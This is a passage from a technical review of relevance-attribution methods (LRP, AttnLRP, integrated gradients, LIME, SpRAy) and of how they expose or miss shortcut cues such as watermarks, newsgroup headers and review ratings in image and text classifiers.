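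Without ε, the rule is the same as gradient times input, as Arras and colleagues prove. Suppose each output neuron already has the relevance *R*ⱼ = *z*ⱼ · ∂*f*/∂*z*ⱼ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to an input neuron *z*ᵢ is Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ · ∂*f*/∂*z*ⱼ. Multiplying by *z*ᵢ and replacing ∂*f*/∂*z*ⱼ with *R*ⱼ/*z*ⱼ gives the epsilon rule with ε = 0. A ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative values into zero, leaves positive values and their gradients unchanged, so the equivalence holds for whole networks of linear layers and ReLUs, where plain LRP can be computed with an ordinary gradient calculation.

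### Why plain LRP breaks down in Transformers

BERT and LLMs are Transformers, networks in which attention layers carry information from one position to another. Gradient times input doesn't conserve relevance in them. The sum of its scores measures how fast the output grows when all inputs grow by the same percentage, so the scores add up to a layer's output when a 1% increase in its inputs raises its output by 1%. Linear layers without biases behave this way, but several parts of a Transformer do not.

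The most serious problem is normalisation. A LayerNorm layer subtracts the mean from a set of values and divides by their standard deviation. If all the values grow by 1%, so does the standard deviation, and the result barely changes. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that the relevance left after this step is

Σ *R*(inputs) = [1 − Var / (Var + ε)] · Σ *R*(outputs)

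where ε is now the small constant inside the normalisation formula. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, about one millionth of the total remains. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel, so their sum has nothing to do with the prediction.

Products cause the opposite error. If both factors grow by 1%, the product grows by about 2%, so gradient times input assigns the factors a total of twice the product's relevance. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) found this doubling in Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer that multiplies some of its internal signals together.

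Attention outputs a weighted average of the values at different positions, and the weights themselves depend on the tokens. Ali and colleagues derive the resulting error, an extra term that depends on the covariance between the tokens' embeddings and the attention scores that determine their weights. They also compared the sum of the token or pixel relevance scores with the model's output. For a Transformer trained on handwritten digits, the relationship was almost the reverse of the expected one.

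If the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization are treated as constants during the explanation, each attention layer becomes an ordinary weighted sum and the epsilon rule applies. With this change, the sum of the relevance scores came much closer to the model's output, and the small remaining gaps were attributed to biases. However, a token can also influence a prediction by changing how much attention other tokens receive, and this method gives no relevance to that influence.

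### AttnLRP's rules

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) extended LRP to the attention weights. An attention layer computes a query, key and value from the hidden state at each position. It multiplies the query at one position by the keys at the others to get matching scores, applies softmax to turn these into attention weights, and uses the weights to average the values. AttnLRP follows these steps in reverse.

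The computation begins with attention's weighted average, a sum of products *a* · *v*, where *a* is an attention weight and *v* a value. The epsilon rule divides the relevance among the products, and each product's share is then split equally between *a* and *v*. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with the Shapley value, a game-theory method that averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. Because a product is zero if either factor is zero, both factors receive equal credit.

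The attention weights then pass their half back through softmax to the matching scores *z*:

*R*(*z*ᵢ) = *z*ᵢ · [*R*(*a*ᵢ) − *a*ᵢ · Σⱼ *R*(*a*ⱼ)]

The softmax step doesn't conserve relevance. Softmax produces equal, non-zero weights even when every matching score is zero, and Achtibat and colleagues treat this default output as a hidden bias that absorbs part of the relevance. The relevance that reaches the matching scores is then split equally between query and key, because a matching score is also a sum of products.

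For example, suppose the last position attends to the Chinese mark with a matching score of 2.2 and to an ordinary word with a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. If the value is 2 at the mark and 0 at the word, the output is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. Let its relevance also be 1.8. Half of this relevance, 0.9, goes to the mark's value, and the other half goes to its attention weight. Of the attention weight's 0.9, only 2.2 × (0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.2 gets through softmax, and the hidden bias absorbs the other 0.7. The mark's key and the last position's query each receive 0.1. The mark therefore gets 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 through its value and key. Under the rule of Ali and colleagues, it would get the full 1.8 through its value.

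Achtibat and colleagues keep the earlier solution for normalisation and show that it follows from their own framework. The division by the standard deviation passes relevance back unchanged. Activation functions also pass it back unchanged, since each has one input and one output.

Arras and colleagues show that software can compute AttnLRP as gradient times input on a slightly altered network, without a separate program for every layer. The alterations make the software treat some quantities as constants when it calculates gradients, but do not change the model's predictions.

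| Part of the network | What happens to its relevance | What the software treats as constant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Inputs share it in proportion to their contributions | Nothing |
| Activation function *g*(*z*) | The input receives all of it | The ratio *g*(*z*)/*z* |
| Normalisation | The division passes it back unchanged | The standard deviation |
| Softmax | Matching scores receive part, a hidden bias the rest | Nothing |
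| Product *a* · *b* | Each factor receives half | Half of the product |

The software replaces a product *ab* with 0.5*ab* + [0.5*ab*], where the part in brackets is treated as a constant. The value is still *ab*, but the gradient with respect to *a* is now 0.5*b* instead of *b*. Multiplying this gradient by *a* gives 0.5*ab*, so each factor gets half the relevance and the total is no longer doubled. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had already used this method for the products in Mamba.

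An explanation then takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. In tests by Arras and colleagues, this version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software. A token's score is the sum of the scores over its embedding.

### The dispute over products

With three or more factors, the equal split can give different scores depending on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, AttnLRP's rule gives 12 to the factor 4 and 6 each to 2 and 3. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the rule gives 12 to the factor 2 and 6 each to 3 and 4. The table also shows the scores from other methods, with a baseline of zero for integrated gradients.

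| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (set to zero) | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Equal split, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

The equal split violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with the same output for every input should have the same explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to LRP in 2017, with a different example. Gradients meet the requirement because they depend only on the function the network computes. AttnLRP alters the gradients to restore conservation, and the result depends on where in the calculation it alters them.

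Two networks with identical outputs rely on a shortcut to the same degree, so if their relevance scores differ, at least one set of scores measures that reliance poorly.

You et al. confirmed the effect in two small image classifiers that had the same weights but multiplied queries, keys and values in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, where an invariant method would have 1. But invariance alone did not guarantee good scores. Integrated gradients gave identical results for both classifiers, yet its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, compared with roughly zero for AttnLRP. The classifiers lacked the softmax that separates the two multiplications in a standard Transformer and prevents reordering, so it is still unclear how much the violation distorts explanations of BERT or an LLM.

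Ali and colleagues instead send relevance only through the values. This avoids both the equal split and the softmax rule, which You and colleagues also criticise. They argue that a rule based on gradients captures only the effect of a small change in a matching score, which is slight when several scores are large but similar, even though removing the token could change the output a great deal.

On BERT, the value-only method's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out scores for short film-review sentences, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. For full-length reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the improvement on the short sentences came from changing the middle and later layers. Arras and colleagues tested whether the scores pointed to the subject of a verb. They found that AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama 3 but the value-only method did better on GPT-2, and they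 could not explain why.

So no method is clearly best. Leave-one-out, the measure used by You and colleagues, removes one token at a time, so it works badly when several tokens carry the same information, as the tokens of a watermark do.

### Reading the scores of the constructed review

All the signed methods give the constructed review the same scores because its classifier is linear and the mark is a single feature. In practice, a tokenizer would split the mark into several tokens that share its weight. If six tokens share it equally, each scores 2.77 / 6 = 0.46, slightly less than "fine" at 0.5. A reader who ranks single tokens would see "drags" first, "fine" second and the six fragments after them, and could easily conclude that the classifier relies on opinion words. Adding the scores of all six fragments gives the mark's full score of 2.77.

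Summing over fragments works only with a suitable score. With absolute gradients, the six fragments also add up to 2.77. With squared gradients, each scores 0.21 and together they reach only 1.28, less than the 2.25 for "drags". The squared norm makes a cue look weaker merely because the tokenizer cuts it into more pieces. Averaging over the string would have a similar effect, since the average would still be 0.46.

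Adding the scores doesn't help if every piece has a score of zero. Suppose a different model adds 2.77 to the log-odds if it finds any of the line's four characters, no matter how many. Deleting one character leaves three, so the output stays the same. Leave-one-out therefore gives all four a score of zero, even though deleting the whole line lowers the log-odds by 2.77.

The other methods give different scores in this case. If the model counts the characters and caps the count at one, the function is flat when all four are present, so gradient times input also gives them zero. Integrated gradients starts from an empty baseline and passes through the region below the cap, where the characters still affect the output, so it gives each of them 0.69. LIME's scores fall between these two. If it deletes each character with probability one half and weights all copies equally, all four are missing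 in only one copy in sixteen. Each character then scores 0.35, and the sum is 1.39, half the true effect. Giving more weight to copies that resemble the original lowers the scores further.

A missing watermark is even harder to detect. Without the mark, the constructed review has log-odds of −2.39. Its remaining tokens include "drags" at −1.5 and "fine" at +0.5, so a heatmap would make it look as if the classifier rated the review negative because of "drags". The other −1.39 comes from the bias, which penalizes the review for lacking the mark, but the heatmap doesn't show the bias because it belongs to no token.

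Some versions of LRP distribute the bias equally among the inputs so that the scores add up to the output. Here, that would change "drags" to −2.19 and "fine" to −0.19, so "fine" would appear to be a negative word.

An analyst learns more by keeping the bias separate and comparing the token scores with the label. Suppose the words of a mildly positive review contribute +1.0 in total, but the missing mark lowers the log-odds to −0.39, so the classifier labels the review negative. The analyst can tell from this mismatch that something other than the visible words affected the result, but not what it was. To score the missing mark, the analyst could compare the review with a baseline copy that includes the mark, and attribute the difference of −2.77 to the mark's absence. But the analyst would already have to suspect the mark to choose that baseline.

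## Watermarks in image classifiers, and a 2026 test of the explanation

The best-known Clever Hans case in machine learning is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright line. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found this shortcut when they used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the local patterns in eight areas of a picture and passes the summaries to a linear classifier.

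The two classifiers were almost equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse photographs above the rest, was 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. But in the heatmaps, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's lay on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same online picture collection. Researchers had used the photographs for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

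Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared, and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

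These edits are the best evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relies on the tag, but they cover only a few pictures. Across the whole test set, the classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones. The tagged photographs probably weren't just easier, because the deep network did about equally well on both groups.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference between the classifiers. The Fisher vector classifier describes each area of the picture separately, so it can easily use a tag that is always in the same corner. The deep network had already been trained on many pictures of horse-like animals in ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses, so it could reuse what it had learned.

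### Finding strategies by clustering heatmaps

Four in five horse photographs had no tag, so someone who checked only a few heatmaps could easily have missed the problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups. Each group represents one way the classifier reaches its answer.

SpRAy first computes a heatmap for every image in the class and shrinks it to a grid of, for example, 20 × 20 values. It then links each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most. If *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 when heatmaps *i* and *j* are linked and 0 when they are not, and *d*ᵢ is the number of links that heatmap *i* has, the links define a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

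*L* = *D* − *W*

Here *W* contains the *w*ᵢⱼ and *D* has the *d*ᵢ on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of *L* show how many groups there are. To see why, suppose that the heatmaps form two groups with no links between them. Take a vector *v* that is 1 for every heatmap in one group and 0 for the others. Multiplying it by *L* gives

(*Lv*)ᵢ = *d*ᵢ*v*ᵢ − Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

For a heatmap in the chosen group, this is its total number of links minus its number of links within the group, which is 0 because all its links are within the group. For a heatmap outside the group, both terms are 0. The vector is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, and each separate group contributes one.

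Real groups usually have a few links between them, so these eigenvalues are small instead of exactly 0. The analyst looks for a sudden jump in the sorted eigenvalues and counts the ones before it. A standard clustering algorithm then uses the eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a group, and a person looks at examples from each group to decide what they have in common.

The Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps fell into four groups. The relevance lay on a horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other parts of a riding competition in another. The other two groups were tagged photographs, one in portrait format and one in landscape. Clustering the photographs instead of the heatmaps did not put the tagged ones in a separate group, because the tag covers only a few pixels.

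SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when checking its heatmaps by hand. The network needed square pictures, so the software padded the others by repeating the pixels at their borders. In aeroplane photographs this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

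### Chinese watermarks in ImageNet

ImageNet's standard training set has 1,000 classes, too many for a person to inspect the eigenvalues of each. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, added a score that ranks the classes automatically. A class scores high when its groups of heatmaps are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. They applied the score to VGG-16, a widely used image network, and inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. A high score was a good indicator of a suspicious cue, but some classes with very low scores had one too.

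Groups of heatmaps for the class "carton" showed two watermarks: Chinese characters across the middle of the picture, and a small mark in Latin letters from the trading site Alibaba in the bottom right corner. Other groups showed a watermark on garbage trucks, a grey border around mountain bikes, and the heads of shop mannequins wearing stoles.

A person still has to judge each group. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the suspicious group, in which the relevance lay on men's bare chests, came third. A heatmap can also be hard to read when a watermark covers the object, because the same pixels show both. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* addresses this kind of problem by splitting one heatmap into several, each for a different pattern inside the network. For a basketball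 picture, the separate heatmaps show the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball.

Anders and colleagues tested the cues by copying each one onto every validation picture from 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell when they added the Chinese characters and collapsed when they added the pattern of cut lines from the "jigsaw puzzle" class. The Alibaba mark had only a weak effect, perhaps because it is small and training often cropped it out. The garbage truck watermark also changed accuracy very little, although it had formed a clear group with high relevance. A cue can therefore stand out in the heatmaps even if adding it to other pictures rarely changes the classifier's answer.

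SpRAy can also miss a cue that matters. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits and, for each network, coloured a fifth of the examples of one digit. When they then coloured all the validation digits, five of the networks fell below 30% accuracy, compared with 98–99% on uncoloured digits. Two others had barely learned the colour, although the correlation was equally strong for all ten. The network trained with coloured eights often mistook other coloured digits for eights, but SpRAy found no separate group for that network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) likewise reports that SpRAy works poorly when a cue is complex or when very few examples break the correlation.

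The Chinese watermarks affect far more classes than carton. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 pretrained image networks without using heatmaps. They made four copies of each of 998 ImageNet pictures and added seven random symbols to each copy, using Chinese, Latin or Hindi script or numerals. For every class, they measured how well its logit separated the marked pictures from the originals, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the probability that a random marked picture gets a higher logit than a random original. A value of 0.5 means the mark makes no difference to the ranking.

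For Latin letters, Hindi script and numerals, the classes with the highest values naturally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". The values for Chinese characters were clearly higher, and the top classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no particular connection with writing. In GoogLeNet, one of the 20 networks, up to 285 of the 1,000 class logits were sensitive to the Chinese characters. Some classes' logits fell when the characters appeared, which means those classes responded to the absence of a watermark.

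A shift in a logit doesn't always change the label, so these values don't measure how many labels would be wrong. Bykov and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zhiheng Li and others in which adding transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation pictures lowered accuracy by 10.6% on average.

### A test with three kinds of training data

The horse case suggests that if a heatmap highlights a watermark, the model relies on it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this by checking whether heatmaps also highlight the watermark in models for which it was not a useful cue.

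They collected 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In one, a translucent white logo with lettering appeared near the top of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, the same proportions as for the Chinese line in the constructed film reviews. In another, it appeared in half of the pictures of each animal. The third had no watermarks. The logo covered about 12% of the pixels.

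For each version, the researchers trained 25 convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table shows the networks' AUROC, here the probability that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image.

| Training pictures | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested on half of each marked | Tested on none marked |
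|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each marked | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None marked | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on the 80/20 version (the shortcut models) had learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. It fell less on pictures without watermarks, probably because a missing watermark lowers every picture's "dog" score and so leaves the ranking mostly intact. The networks trained with the watermark on half of each class (the balanced models) did equally well on all three test sets.

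Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps with five methods. These were integrated gradients, the related method Gradient SHAP, an older method called deconvolution, and two versions of LRP. One version used the epsilon rule and the other the alpha-beta rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. For each heatmap, they calculated

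relative importance = (mean |*R*| over the watermark's pixels) / (mean |*R*| over all pixels)

A value of 1 means the watermark's pixels are as relevant as the average pixel, and 2 means they are twice as relevant. If the heatmaps mainly reflected what a model had learned about the animals, this value would be much higher for the shortcut models than for the others. The table gives the averages for the marked pictures.

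| Method | Shortcut models | Balanced models | Models trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The explanations highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of model, most strongly in the models trained without watermarks. On the unmarked copies, the average relative importance of the same pixels was always between 0.97 and 1.24. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no model, gave the watermark a relative importance of 1.7. Moving the watermark to random positions made little difference to the results.

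The presence of the watermark in a picture explained 45% to 67% of the variance in relative importance, depending on the method, while the difference between shortcut and balanced models explained only 2% or 3%. Including the models trained without watermarks raised the share explained by training condition to between 8% and 31%, but those models gave the watermark more relevance than the shortcut models did.

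The 3% figure understates the difference between shortcut and balanced models. It is a share of the variance across marked and unmarked pictures together, and most of that variance comes from the presence of the mark. The published averages and standard errors imply that, among marked pictures alone, the difference between the two kinds of model accounts for roughly 10% to 20% of the variance. All five methods gave the watermark more relevance in the shortcut models, but the difference is too small for anyone to recognise a shortcut model from a single heatmap.

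The result also affects SpRAy. Clark and colleagues looked for the pattern that varied most across the heatmaps of marked pictures, and the watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for every method and every kind of model. SpRAy could therefore find a group of heatmaps that all highlight a watermark even if the model had learned nothing from the watermark.

### Why a bright watermark gets a high score

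The arithmetic of the methods partly explains this. LRP with the epsilon rule is closely related to gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Clark and colleagues rescaled the pixel values to run from 0 (darkest) to 1 (lightest), so a white pixel gets a larger score than a dark one with the same gradient.

They tested the effect of this by reversing the code, so that white became 0 and black became 1. The pictures contained the same information, and newly trained networks were just as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its pixels. The same happened with integrated gradients for the shortcut and balanced models.

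For example, suppose a model multiplies a light pixel's value of 0.9 by a weight of 1, adding 0.9 to the logit. In the reversed code, the pixel's value is 0.1, and a model with a weight of −1 and a bias of +1 produces the same 0.9, since 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Gradient times input gives the pixel a score of 0.9 in the original model and −0.1 in the reversed one, although the two models give the same output for every picture.

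The choice of baseline has the same effect. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients compares the picture with a black one in the usual code and a white one in the reversed code, so a white watermark differs greatly from the baseline in the usual code and hardly at all in the reversed code. The natural baseline for measuring what the watermark itself changed is the same picture without the watermark; comparing with a black or white picture does not measure this.

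Deconvolution and the alpha-beta version of LRP still gave the watermark extra relevance in the reversed code, so brightness does not fully explain the effect. Clark and colleagues suggest that these two methods respond more to sharp edges. In a separate experiment, they made photographs of animals and vehicles darker or lighter. With every method except deconvolution, the share of relevance assigned to lightness rose in lighter photographs and fell in darker ones, whether or not lightness had indicated the class during training.

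### Does the highlighting count as an error?

Clark and colleagues judge a heatmap by whether it highlights features that carry information about the label. By that standard, highlighting the watermark in a balanced model is a mistake. But a feature can affect a model's output without being informative. If a watermark covers part of a dog's ear, a good classifier may use the rest of the watermark to estimate what the ear looks like underneath. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and a faithful heatmap should highlight it because it contributes to the prediction.

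The models trained without watermarks also responded somewhat to the mark. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.85 when most dog pictures and few cat pictures had it. Some of the relevance on the watermark may therefore reflect a real disturbance in the output. The paper does not report how much adding the mark to a picture changed each logit, so it is hard to tell how much of the relevance was justified. The simple rule still fails, because even a faithful heatmap of a harmless suppressor could look much the same as a heatmap of a shortcut.

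Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the scores. In a shortcut model, the watermark should usually count in favour of "dog", even in a picture of a cat, whereas its effect in a balanced model could point either way. Delzer and Bender show signed heatmaps for a classifier that had learned to detect smiles partly from a bold watermark. The watermark counted towards "smiling" and against "not smiling". Adding up the signed scores over the watermark's pixels might have made Clark and colleagues' shortcut and balanced models easier to tell apart.

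The watermark experiment was also limited to one fairly small network design, with three convolutional layers, and to the default settings of each explanation method. The researchers chose a conspicuous watermark, so the explanations might highlight a faint one less. Different networks or settings might give better results, but a user would have to show that for the model in question.

### Choosing a control model

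A bright watermark in a heatmap is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut. The next step is to compare the heatmap with one from a control model, which has the same design but was trained on data in which the watermark is absent or uninformative. If the watermark is equally bright in both heatmaps, its brightness is not evidence of a shortcut.

Clark and colleagues' results show that the choice of control matters. The shortcut models gave the watermark more relevance than the balanced models did, as they should, but less than the models trained without watermarks did. The second comparison would wrongly suggest that the shortcut models did not rely on the watermark. The better control is a model trained on data where the watermark is common, and equally common in both classes.

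The difference between the models is also so small that variation between pictures and between training runs can hide it. With the epsilon version of LRP, the models differed by about 0.2, while the watermark scored almost 2. An analyst should compute explanations for both models on the same pictures, so that differences between pictures cancel out, and average over many pictures and several training runs.

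In the horse study, the deep network served as an informal control. Its heatmap did not highlight the copyright tag, which is evidence against the idea that the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the tag only because it was conspicuous. But the two classifiers differed in design and training, and the researchers used different LRP rules for them. The main evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag comes from removing and adding it, and Clark and colleagues' results do not weaken that evidence.

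### From pixels to tokens

Text has no edges or brightness, so the results for white logos do not transfer directly. But several explanation methods for text also multiply gradients by input values, here the values in a token's embedding. If two tokens have the same gradients and one has an embedding twice as large in the same direction, that token gets twice the score. A token that was rare in pretraining received few updates, so its embedding may have an unusual size or direction. The pieces of a Chinese copyright line are rare tokens for an English model, and they could get high or low scores for that reason alone. Clark and colleagues did not test text, so their figures do not show how large this effect would be.

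The experiment with the reversed colour code has a counterpart in BERT. The model adds each token's embedding to a position embedding, which records where the token stands in the text. Adding the same list of numbers to all token embeddings and subtracting it from all position embeddings leaves the sums, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. But if a method multiplies the gradients by the token embeddings alone, its relevance scores change. Using the sum of the two embeddings avoids this problem.

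SpRAy also needs adapting for text. Its grid works for the horse tag because the tag is always in roughly the same place. A copyright line at the end of a review might start at token 60 in one text and token 400 in another, so two heatmaps that both highlight it would not match position by position. One solution is to sum the scores for each vocabulary item and compare the totals.

The comparison with a control model carries over to text more easily, because adding a line is simple. In the constructed collection, adding the Chinese line to another 300 negative reviews would put it in 80% of each class, so its presence would be uncorrelated with the label. A linear classifier trained on the new collection would give the line a weight of 0, compared with 2.77 in the original. A fine-tuned BERT would probably still give it some relevance. But if both versions of BERT start from the same pretrained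 model, the line's tokens start with the same embeddings, so an unusual embedding should affect the scores in both. The analyst can then sum the signed scores over the line in each model and compare the totals.

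## Cues found in real text: newsgroup headers, review ratings and topic words

Text collections also contain accidental cues like the copyright tag in the horse photographs. A well-known example is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from internet discussion groups of the early 1990s. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine (SVM) to distinguish the collection's messages about atheism from those about Christianity. SVMs were a common type of classifier before neural networks became dominant, and the version they used has no list of word weights to inspect.

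The classifier labelled 94% of held-out messages correctly. But when Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain one of its predictions, the high-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion and come from the header, the technical information at the top of a message. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

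If the two classes were the same size, a rule based only on the word "Posting" would be right about 72% of the time. The word is therefore a strong cue, but the classifier needed others to reach 94% accuracy. When the headers were removed, the classifier relied on another shortcut, the names of people who posted often.

The researchers collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to test the classifier on text from another source. They also trained a second SVM after removing many of the suspicious words by hand.

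| Training data | Accuracy on 20 Newsgroups | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Again, the classifier with the higher held-out accuracy did worse elsewhere. The gain of almost 12 points from cleaning is good evidence that the original classifier relied on the removed words. But even the cleaned classifier did much worse on web pages than on messages, so other differences between the two kinds of text probably contributed to the original drop.

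*GrASP* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) found cues in the same collection without explaining a model. Its software searches for patterns of words and grammatical features that are common in one class and rare in the other. It found 133 patterns that separated Christianity from atheism and other religious topics with at least 75% precision. The researchers judged 40 of them irrelevant, including the names "keith" and "mozumder" and the word "cheers".

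They then removed every training message that matched one of the 40 patterns and trained a small neural network on the rest. It scored 72.5% on the web pages, compared with 67.4% for the same network trained on an equally large sample of unfiltered messages. On 20 Newsgroups it scored 80.0%, slightly below the 81.0% of the network trained on unfiltered messages. The web page scores varied by several points across the five training runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

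### Can lay users repair a classifier?

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people with no training in machine learning could improve the original SVM. They recruited ten people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw explanations of ten messages, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the SVM once for each person, without the words that person had marked, which produced ten classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, and a third round brought the total to 250.

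The average accuracy on the web pages improved, although the participants had never seen those pages. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so all three rounds took about 11 minutes of human work per classifier. Results were better when software chose messages whose explanations together covered many important words than when it chose messages at random. Participants removed an average of 200 words with the first method and 157 with random messages. They largely agreed with each other, and 174 of the 200 words were marked by at least half of them.

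This shows that lay people can use such explanations. Every participant worked from LIME explanations, however, so the result doesn't establish whether the explanations were necessary. Participants might have done as well with a plain list of the words that correlate most with each label, which would also have included "Posting".

The task was also fairly easy, since header words look out of place in a discussion of religion. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pouya Pezeshkpour and colleagues used cues that are harder to notice. They planted neutral adjectives, common first names or gendered pronouns in film reviews so that these words indicated the label during training. Nine graduate students then examined reviews the model had misclassified and tried to name the cue. They could also test the model on their own text. With integrated gradients, they identified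 the planted words only 31.6% of the time.

### Ratings in film reviews

Reviews in IMDB, a standard dataset for sentiment classification, sometimes include the reviewer's numerical rating. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* draws its "7/10" example from this dataset and uses a large version of RoBERTa as the classifier.

MiCE searches for a small edit that changes the classifier's label. It hides the tokens with the largest gradients and has a language model fill the gaps with text that suits the opposite label. It then varies how much text it hides to keep the edit as small as possible. MiCE therefore uses relevance scores to choose where to edit, but the changed label is the evidence that the classifier relies on the edited text.

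The researchers applied MiCE to 5,000 reviews and examined the 902 whose label changed after edits to no more than 5% of the text. In edits from positive to negative, MiCE removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" far more often than expected from their frequency in the reviews, and it often inserted "1" or "4". In edits from negative to positive, it removed "4/10" and inserted "10". The inserted numbers are weaker evidence than the removed ones, because the language model that wrote them was also trained on IMDB reviews and could have learned there that low numbers go with negative reviews.

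Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured the effect of the ratings more directly. They trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews, tested it on 100 that contained a rating, and then changed only the rating in those reviews.

| Change to the rating | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Removed | 9% |
| Replaced with 10 minus the rating | 34% |
| Replaced with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

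Removing and reversing the rating have such different effects because most reviewers give a rating that matches their text. If the rating and the text each add to BERT's log-odds, as the mark and the wording do in the constructed reviews, removing the rating changes the label only when the text's contribution favors the opposite label. Reversing the rating also changes the label when the text supports the original rating but shifts the log-odds less than the rating does.

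On that interpretation, the rating outweighed everything else in 38% of the reviews. In the other 62%, inserting the most extreme contrary rating did not change BERT's label, so BERT did not ignore the text in every review that contained a rating. These percentages come from only 100 reviews and are uncertain by several points.

Relevance explanations often revealed the ratings. A number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 78% of the reviews with integrated gradients, 64% with plain gradients and 1.7% with random choice. These figures can be higher than the share of changed labels because a rating can contribute a lot to a prediction without deciding it. The study had no control model, so it is unclear how often a number would have ranked as high in a model that had not learned to use ratings.

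The same paper proposes a method that first finds the training reviews with the most influence on a prediction and then highlights words in them. This can reveal a pattern that does not appear in the review being explained. Depending on the version, the method put a number among the top five tokens for 48% to 99% of the reviews. In the study with graduate students, one version raised the success rate from 31.6% to 47.0%.

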